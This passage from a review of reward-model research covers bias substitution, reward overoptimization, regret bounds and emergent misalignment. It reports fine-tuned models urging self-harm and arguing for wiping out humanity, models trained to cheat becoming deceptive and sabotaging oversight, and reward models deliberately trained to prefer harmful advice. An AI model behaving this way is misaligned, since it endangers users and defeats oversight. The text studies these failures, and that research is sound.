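The method almost eliminated the planted formatting biases but reduced the natural length bias only slightly. Good answers are often longer, so a correlation of zero between length and reward would not be the right target. Length is also harder to remove without losing some information about quality. The flattery test may be too easy, because it used one fixed sentence and real flattery is more varied.

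Policies trained on the DIR reward model also did better. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, the average score on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.8 for the baseline to 66.2, and answers to another set of questions shortened from 754 tokens to 679. About three-quarters of the gain in the average score came from TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, while reading comprehension fell from 66.5 to 62.0. A simpler method that subtracts a fixed penalty for every token lowered the average score to 61.4.

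Li and colleagues also tried removing length and flattery together, which made each correction slightly weaker. Accuracy on the flattery test was 84.4%, compared with 88.6% when they removed only flattery, and the correlation with length was 0.44, compared with 0.42 when they removed only length. The combined method still beat the ordinary reward model on both measures.

### What happens to the other biases

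In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a recent reward model with 8 billion weights. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score, using $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
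| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 = not at all, 1 = perfectly) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the measure of flattery didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage to them.

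Confidence may have risen because hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages. With the largest penalty, a seven-token phrase such as "I'm not certain, but I think" would lower the score by 0.56 points. Lamparth and colleagues add that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. But the penalty might also have led the policy to leave out useful working, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

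Answer length is also connected to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage a policy to agree with users, although this didn't happen measurably in the trivia experiment.

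Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by their effects on true quality and on the biases that engineers weren't trying to remove.

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success, with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the engineers know the true quality of every answer. The result of training also depends on the starting policy, because the reward only rescales that policy's probabilities. If the policy never gives overconfident answers, a reward for confidence has no effect. If it gives them occasionally, training can make them common, even though the reward model and its benchmark score are the same in both cases.

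A published correction for length shows how a fixed test can mislead. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of questions. But this figure pools answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the original one. A policy trains on answers to the same question, so it would respond to the new bias.

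Engineers can detect substitution by using the corrected reward to train a policy, or at least to select answers, and then measuring several features of the result. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery with at least two starting policies. They surveyed 30 papers on removing biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Their own test can rule it out only for the features that engineers measure.

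### What benchmark scores predict

Most reward model benchmarks contain fixed answers and check whether the better one gets the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of this kind. It uses new prompts written by people instead of prompts from existing tests, so it better tests unfamiliar cases. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and whether an answer stays on topic. Another category has several equally correct answers for each prompt, which should all get similar scores, above those of the wrong answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

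The scores are a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They are less reliable for reinforcement learning, where a reward model with a high score can train a poor policy if the two come from different base models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the reward model that scored highest on the first RewardBench trained the weakest policy.

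Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the starting policy and have scores of 2 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy makes the first answer $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the second. If another reward model scores them 20 and 10, the first becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. Both reward models rank the answers in the same order and so have the same accuracy, but optimising against the second can move the policy much further from its starting point.

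### Why small errors grow under optimisation

A benchmark measures a reward model's errors on typical answers, but optimisation selects high-scoring answers, some of which score highly because of errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates so much that answers with it outscore all others. Only about two in 1,000 random benchmark pairs would include such an answer. The table shows how often best-of-$n$ sampling would pick an answer with the phrase.

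| Answers sampled | Chance of picking an overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Reinforcement learning can move further from the original policy than sampling can, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common and the next round of training starts from the updated policy. It can produce answers that the original policy would almost never have written and that no rater saw.

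Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting human ratings at every stage would have been expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large model, optimised policies against the smaller models, and then scored the policies' answers with the large one. At first, the scores from both rose. With more optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

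They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the new and original policies give to the new policy's answers. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$\text{gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling, and $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ for reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the RLHF objective. The first term is the benefit of following a mostly correct reward, and the second is the growing cost of its errors.

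Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the gain is $d(1 - 0.1d)$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2.4 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The slope of the curve is $1 - 0.2d$, so the gain peaks at $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to the second row. Reaching the peak of this invented curve would take about 200 billion answers.

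In the experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better policies. But the large reward model was also a neural network, and it may have made some of the same errors as the smaller ones, including errors that people would have noticed. An engineer working with real raters can see the reward model's score rise but can't see the curve of true quality.

### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

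Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examine the same problem mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that if the data cover every possible case, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy loses little true reward compared with the best possible policy. But for any average error, however small, there are realistic data distributions that still allow high regret.

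A choice between single answers shows why both results hold. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error and $D(y)$ the share of the data made up of answer $y$. The error on $y$ can't be more than $\varepsilon / D(y)$, because a larger one would push the average above $\varepsilon$ on its own. The policy picks the wrong answer only if the reward model overrates that answer or underrates the best one, so

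$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{D_{\min}}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest answer. With ten equally common answers and an average error of 0.01, no answer's score can be wrong by more than 0.1, and the regret is at most 0.2. But if one of the answers makes up only a millionth of the data, its score could be wrong by up to 10,000 points. If the data leave an answer out altogether, there is no limit.

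This guarantee is almost useless for language models, because it requires the average error to be smaller than the share of the rarest answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token answers, so that share is at most $10^{-50}$. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF usually does.

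These worst-case results allow the reward model to make any error on a rare answer, but a real network's score for a rare answer depends on how it generalises from common ones. With good inductive biases, its errors may be much smaller than these results allow. But if its biases lead it to reward length or confidence, it will consistently overrate rare answers that are long or confident, and a policy can easily find them.

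### More data, ensembles and reasoning

Recent reward models have improved a lot on benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used people and language models together to select 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million. The reward models trained on them had at most 8 billion weights but led seven benchmarks, ahead of much larger models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit the careful selection of the data as well as the amount. But Lamparth and colleagues used one of these reward models in their experiment with the length penalty, so better data didn't prevent substitution there.

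Averaging several reward models helped in the grid world that McKinney and colleagues studied, but it can't remove a mistake the models share, such as a preference for long answers. In their review of work on language models, Oprea and Bâra conclude that such ensembles make rewards more robust but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

Another approach is to have the reward model reason in writing before it judges. *RM-R1* (2025) trains a model to write criteria for judging conversational answers, or to solve the problem itself if the question involves mathematics or code, before comparing the answers. Its models scored up to 4.9% higher on average across three benchmarks than larger models, including GPT-4o. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that sampling several written judgements and combining them could improve accuracy more than using a larger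 model.

Written reasoning could plausibly reduce some surface biases, because a model that has worked out the answer can rely less on confidence or length as a clue. It seems less likely to help with flattery, where the model may need to contradict the user as well as check a fact. These benchmark results can't show whether it does either under optimisation, because the answers don't come from policies trained against the reward models. A direct test would train one policy against a reasoning reward model and another against an ordinary one, then have people compare the two at several levels of KL divergence. If reasoning helps, the first policy's true quality should peak higher and at a larger KL divergence.

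## Why fine-tuning can teach a broad value instead of a narrow one

Training can teach a rule that is too broad as well as one that is too shallow. Most experiments on this have trained policies, not reward models, so they bear on reward models only indirectly. They show which of two value-like rules a model learns when the data fit both. For example, if every training example shows a language model giving harmful medical advice, the rules "give harmful medical advice" and "give harmful advice" both fit. As with the coin and the wall, only cases outside the training data can show which rule the model learned.

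### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity. When training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

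*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice.

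Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree, so loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward carries far less information than a written answer, the group infers that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

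To look for this representation, they used a second network to split GPT-4o's internal state into about 2.1 million features, and checked which ones became more active after the harmful training. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, so the feature existed before the harmful training. Weakening it in the misaligned models made their answers better. This resembles the path Wentworth hoped for, except that training seems to have drawn on an existing representation of bad behaviour instead of one of human values.

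Whether fine-tuning causes broad misalignment depends on the data. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused it only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

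Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning teaches a broad rule instead of a narrow one. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Researchers first tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When they used twelve parts good advice to one part bad, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

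They then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}_{\text{other subjects}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. The second is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on advice about other subjects, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller $\lambda$, some models learned the broad rule too weakly for it to show. They seemed to have learned only the narrow rule until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights and broad misalignment appeared.

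The group compared narrow and broad solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning: a single vector added to the model's internal state, and low-rank adapters of two sizes.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rescale the fine-tuned weights and measure the loss on bad medical advice at each size | The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually with smaller weights |
| Stability | Add noise to the fine-tuned weights | The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level |
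| Persistence | Remove the penalty and continue training from the narrow solution | The model returned to the broad solution and became misaligned again |

Efficiency in this sense is close to simplicity measured by weight norm. For the stability test, they replaced the weights $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount. For example, if $x$ is (1, 0), $y$ is (0, 1) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, the new weights are (0.8, 0.6). They have the same length as before but point in a different direction.

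The broad solution fits the medical examples better, surprisingly, since both rules call for bad advice on all of them. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and rare failures add a lot to the loss. Suppose the broad solution gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5. The narrow one gives 0.6 to 95% of the bad answers but only 0.0001 to the other 5%, where it fails to recognise the subject, so its average loss is higher.

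| Solution | Average probability of the bad answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Narrow | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The narrow solution does better on average probability but worse on loss, possibly because it fails to recognise some questions as medical. However, language models are good at recognising medical questions, and a model could treat doubtful cases as medical without doing much worse in training. Alternatively, a change that applies to every question may be easier to learn than one that depends on the subject. The training answers were written by a language model told to give subtly harmful advice, so a short general instruction may summarise them well.

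The comparison of losses is also slightly unfair, because the narrow solution was trained to satisfy the penalty as well as to fit the medical data. The persistence test avoids this problem by removing the penalty, which leaves only the medical data to fit. The model then moved away from the narrow solution. Training finds the broad solution when there is no penalty, but it can also leave it, since adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually produced the narrow solution.

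### The same effect in reward models

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and trained each on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. One answer in each pair was sound and the other was plausible but harmful, and they labelled the harmful one as better. They matched the answers in each pair for length and hedging, and used a different language model to write the test pairs so that the reward models couldn't rely on one writer's style.

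Before this training, the Llama reward model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs. After training on medicine, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from the seven subjects left out of its training. After training on finance, the figure was about 97%. A control model learned from 1,000 medical pairs to score the politer of two sound answers higher. It gave the higher score to the harmful answer in only 9.5% of test pairs, so narrow training alone doesn't explain the reversal.

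The change would be hard to notice on a standard benchmark. The overall RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after the financial training and to 78.5% after the medical training, but both scores were still higher than the unmodified Qwen reward model's.

The reversal was much weaker on eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used. The table shows, for some of these questions, how often the Llama reward model preferred the harmful answer.

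| Subject of the question | Before | Trained on medicine | Trained on finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble with a husband | 0% | 69% | 90% |
| Making money quickly | 0% | 21% | 68% |
| Feeling bored | 0% | 8% | 45% |
| Being ruler of the world | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| All eight questions | 0.5% | 17% | 37% |

The new preference is strongest when a user needs advice and weakest when the question is about the model's own opinions or ambitions. The reward model seems to have learned something closer to "prefer bad advice" than "prefer evil".

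Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than the language models they come from. Training Llama on the same pairs by direct preference optimisation raised its preference for harmful answers from 25% to between 67% and 71%, but raised Qwen's only from 23% to about 30%. However, they measured a language model's preference by the average probability of each token, which also depends on an answer's wording, so these figures aren't fully comparable with those for reward models. None of the 800 answers that the trained Llama model wrote itself were misaligned, which suggests that a model's ranking of answers can change a great deal without a visible change in what it writes.

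Before training, the reward model's final internal states for sound and harmful answers were about 28° apart. The harmful training reduced this angle to 3.5° and the politeness training reduced it to 4°. The average gap between the scores also shrank, from 37 points to about 3. Only the harmful training turned the states for harmful answers closer to the direction that the final layer rewards. Because the two kinds of answer were so close together, a small turn may have been enough to reverse the order of their scores.

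Real raters would not prefer harmful answers in every pair, so this experiment is more like sabotage than ordinary labelling error. It also did not try to produce a reward model with only the narrow preference. But it does show that labels on one subject can change a reward model's scores on subjects that had no labels. With good labels, this breadth might be useful. For example, careful labels on medical advice might also help a reward model score legal advice more accurately.

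### Doubts about how broad and robust the effect is

Emergent misalignment can be easy to misread. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen model on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. The first phase made the model broadly misaligned, as expected. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of harmful training.

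The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The difference in length therefore explained much of the apparent cure, but not the original misalignment. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the fine-tuned weights. Rao and colleagues looked for this too and saw one such turn, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour.

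Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether ordinary training could find a less harmful solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, and looked for runs with both lower training loss and better behaviour than another run. The largest improvement in behaviour was about 17 points out of 100 on 24 standard questions, but under 5 points on sets of 200 or more, so most of the apparent improvement came from the small sample. This agrees with Soligo's finding that the narrow solution needs a special penalty, although the study covers only one model and one dataset.

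They also fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers from a chemistry website. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, so part of the effect may come from forgetting earlier safety training rather than from learning a harmful value. However, GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned.

The spread of bad behaviour may also depend on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal states for both sets before fine-tuning. The more a test question's state overlapped with those of the training questions, the more it changed in the same direction as theirs during fine-tuning. At a middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for random directions, but at the last layer it explained only 26%. Corrections spread in much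 the same way under the neural tangent kernel. If this explanation is right, a model could behave badly on many subjects because the questions share features, without having learned one general rule. This would also fit the weak reversal on questions about historical figures.

Domingues and colleagues measured how broad the effect was by testing eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. They scored each behaviour by its increase as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, if a model deceived in 20% of cases before training and 60% afterwards, the score would be 0.5.

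The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8's score may be low because the fine-tuning method changed the attention layers in only a quarter of its network. Ministral's score may be too high because the training also made it less capable. Matched models that trained on good answers to the same prompts changed very little, unlike Zhang's models trained on upvoted chemistry answers.

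Most earlier studies reported a single rate of misalignment on a few questions. That rate predicted the overall amount of change well, but not the kind of change. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on those questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. If fine-tuning only switched on a single concept of evil, different datasets should have produced more similar patterns. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once and used language models as judges, so some of the differences could be noise.

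### Predicting which values change together

Training on a good value can also have wide effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite evidence that making models more empathetic makes them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They measured such effects across 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, including giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's choices.

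They used four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen. For each of 49 values, they trained one copy of every model on 4,000 comparisons and another on 5,000 written examples. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let $a$ be how strongly a model supports value B before it trains on value A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $a'$ be the same measure afterwards. The transfer from A to B is

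$$G(A,B) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a\end{cases}$$

| Support for B before training on A | Support for B afterwards | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

A score of 1 means the model now always supports B, and −1 means it never does. When the smaller Qwen model trained on comparisons, it scored an average of 0.33 on the value it trained on. Its other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, about half as much.

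Liu and colleagues tried to predict these side effects before training. One method compared the values' written descriptions, using a network that gives similar representations to sentences with similar meanings. The more successful methods used the language model's internal states. In one of these, they found a direction for each value by averaging, much as Abootorabi and colleagues did for Schwartz's circle, but with opposing answers instead of neutral ones.

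| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with actual transfer |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 0.05 |
| Internal states (best methods) | 0.45 |
| Ceiling for any symmetric measure | 0.89 |

The highest possible correlation is below 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, but transfer may not be. For example, training a model to be honest might make it more modest, even if training it to be modest has no effect on its honesty. A correlation of 0.45 means the method orders roughly 65% of pairs of transfer scores correctly, compared with 52% for written descriptions and 50% for guessing. This is a real improvement, but it leaves most of the variation in transfer scores unexplained.

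The internal similarities also predicted how well a model would keep to a combination of values. The group trained 64 copies of a Qwen model, each on a different set of six values. They then added a reply to the conversation that violated one of those values and checked whether the model went back to supporting it. Models whose six values had similar internal directions recovered more often (correlation 0.43), but similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict recovery (0.12).

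The relationships between values were largely similar across base models. The correlation between the models' tables of internal similarities averaged 0.84, and the correlation between their tables of actual transfer averaged 0.76. The training method affected transfer more than the choice of model did. Transfer tables for different models trained by the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, but tables from the two methods correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69.

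Some of this agreement probably comes from the experiment, since all the models were trained on the same data and given the same scenarios. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma rank love and freedom differently, but this is compatible with the agreement, because models can group values the same way without ranking them the same way.

### A human concept or only an overlap?

Wang and colleagues point out that people would describe the training task as writing insecure code and its broad effect as being evil, which are different concepts. But people also have the idea of a bad character, which links the two. A reader who saw a programmer sabotage customers' code in chapter one of a novel would not be surprised to find him lying in chapter two. A model trained on stories and news could easily have learned this pattern.

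The failure of written descriptions to predict transfer doesn't show that the model's values aren't human ones, because comparing descriptions is a poor test of human understanding. For example, two of the 66 values are admitting uncertainty and answering well-established questions without needless hedging. A measure of similarity in meaning could place them close together because both descriptions are about confidence, but a person would see that training someone to hedge might make them worse at giving a straight answer. Nobody in the study asked people to predict the transfer between values, so it can't show whether the model's pattern differs from what people would expect.

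The study includes one indirect comparison with human ideas. Liu and colleagues sorted values into four groups according to a model's internal states, and compared these with existing categories based on theories of human values. They scored each grouping on how well it put together values with similar side effects, in standard deviations above random groupings. The model-based groups scored 2.61, the human-based categories 1.62, and a third set, based on similar descriptions, 0.95. The human categories therefore capture part of how values change together in training, but the model's own representations capture more.

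The evidence on harmful training also suggests an overlap. The model that Rao and colleagues trained gave harmful answers to innocent questions but did not become much more willing to fulfil harmful requests, although someone with a general wish to do harm would presumably help others do it. The reward model trained on bad medical advice completely reversed its preferences about home safety but hardly changed its preferences about being ruler of the world. It might have learned the human concept of a bad adviser, which is narrower than evil, or something that usually accompanies bad advice, such as a reckless tone.

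Good advice that sounds reckless can help distinguish a reward model that prefers harm from one that prefers reckless-sounding advice. Suppose a driver's car is sinking in a lake. One answer tells her to smash the side window immediately, and the other calmly recommends waiting inside for help. A model that prefers harm should choose the second answer, because waiting could kill her. A model that chose the first would be rewarding advice for sounding reckless, which coincides with harm in most ordinary advice but not here.
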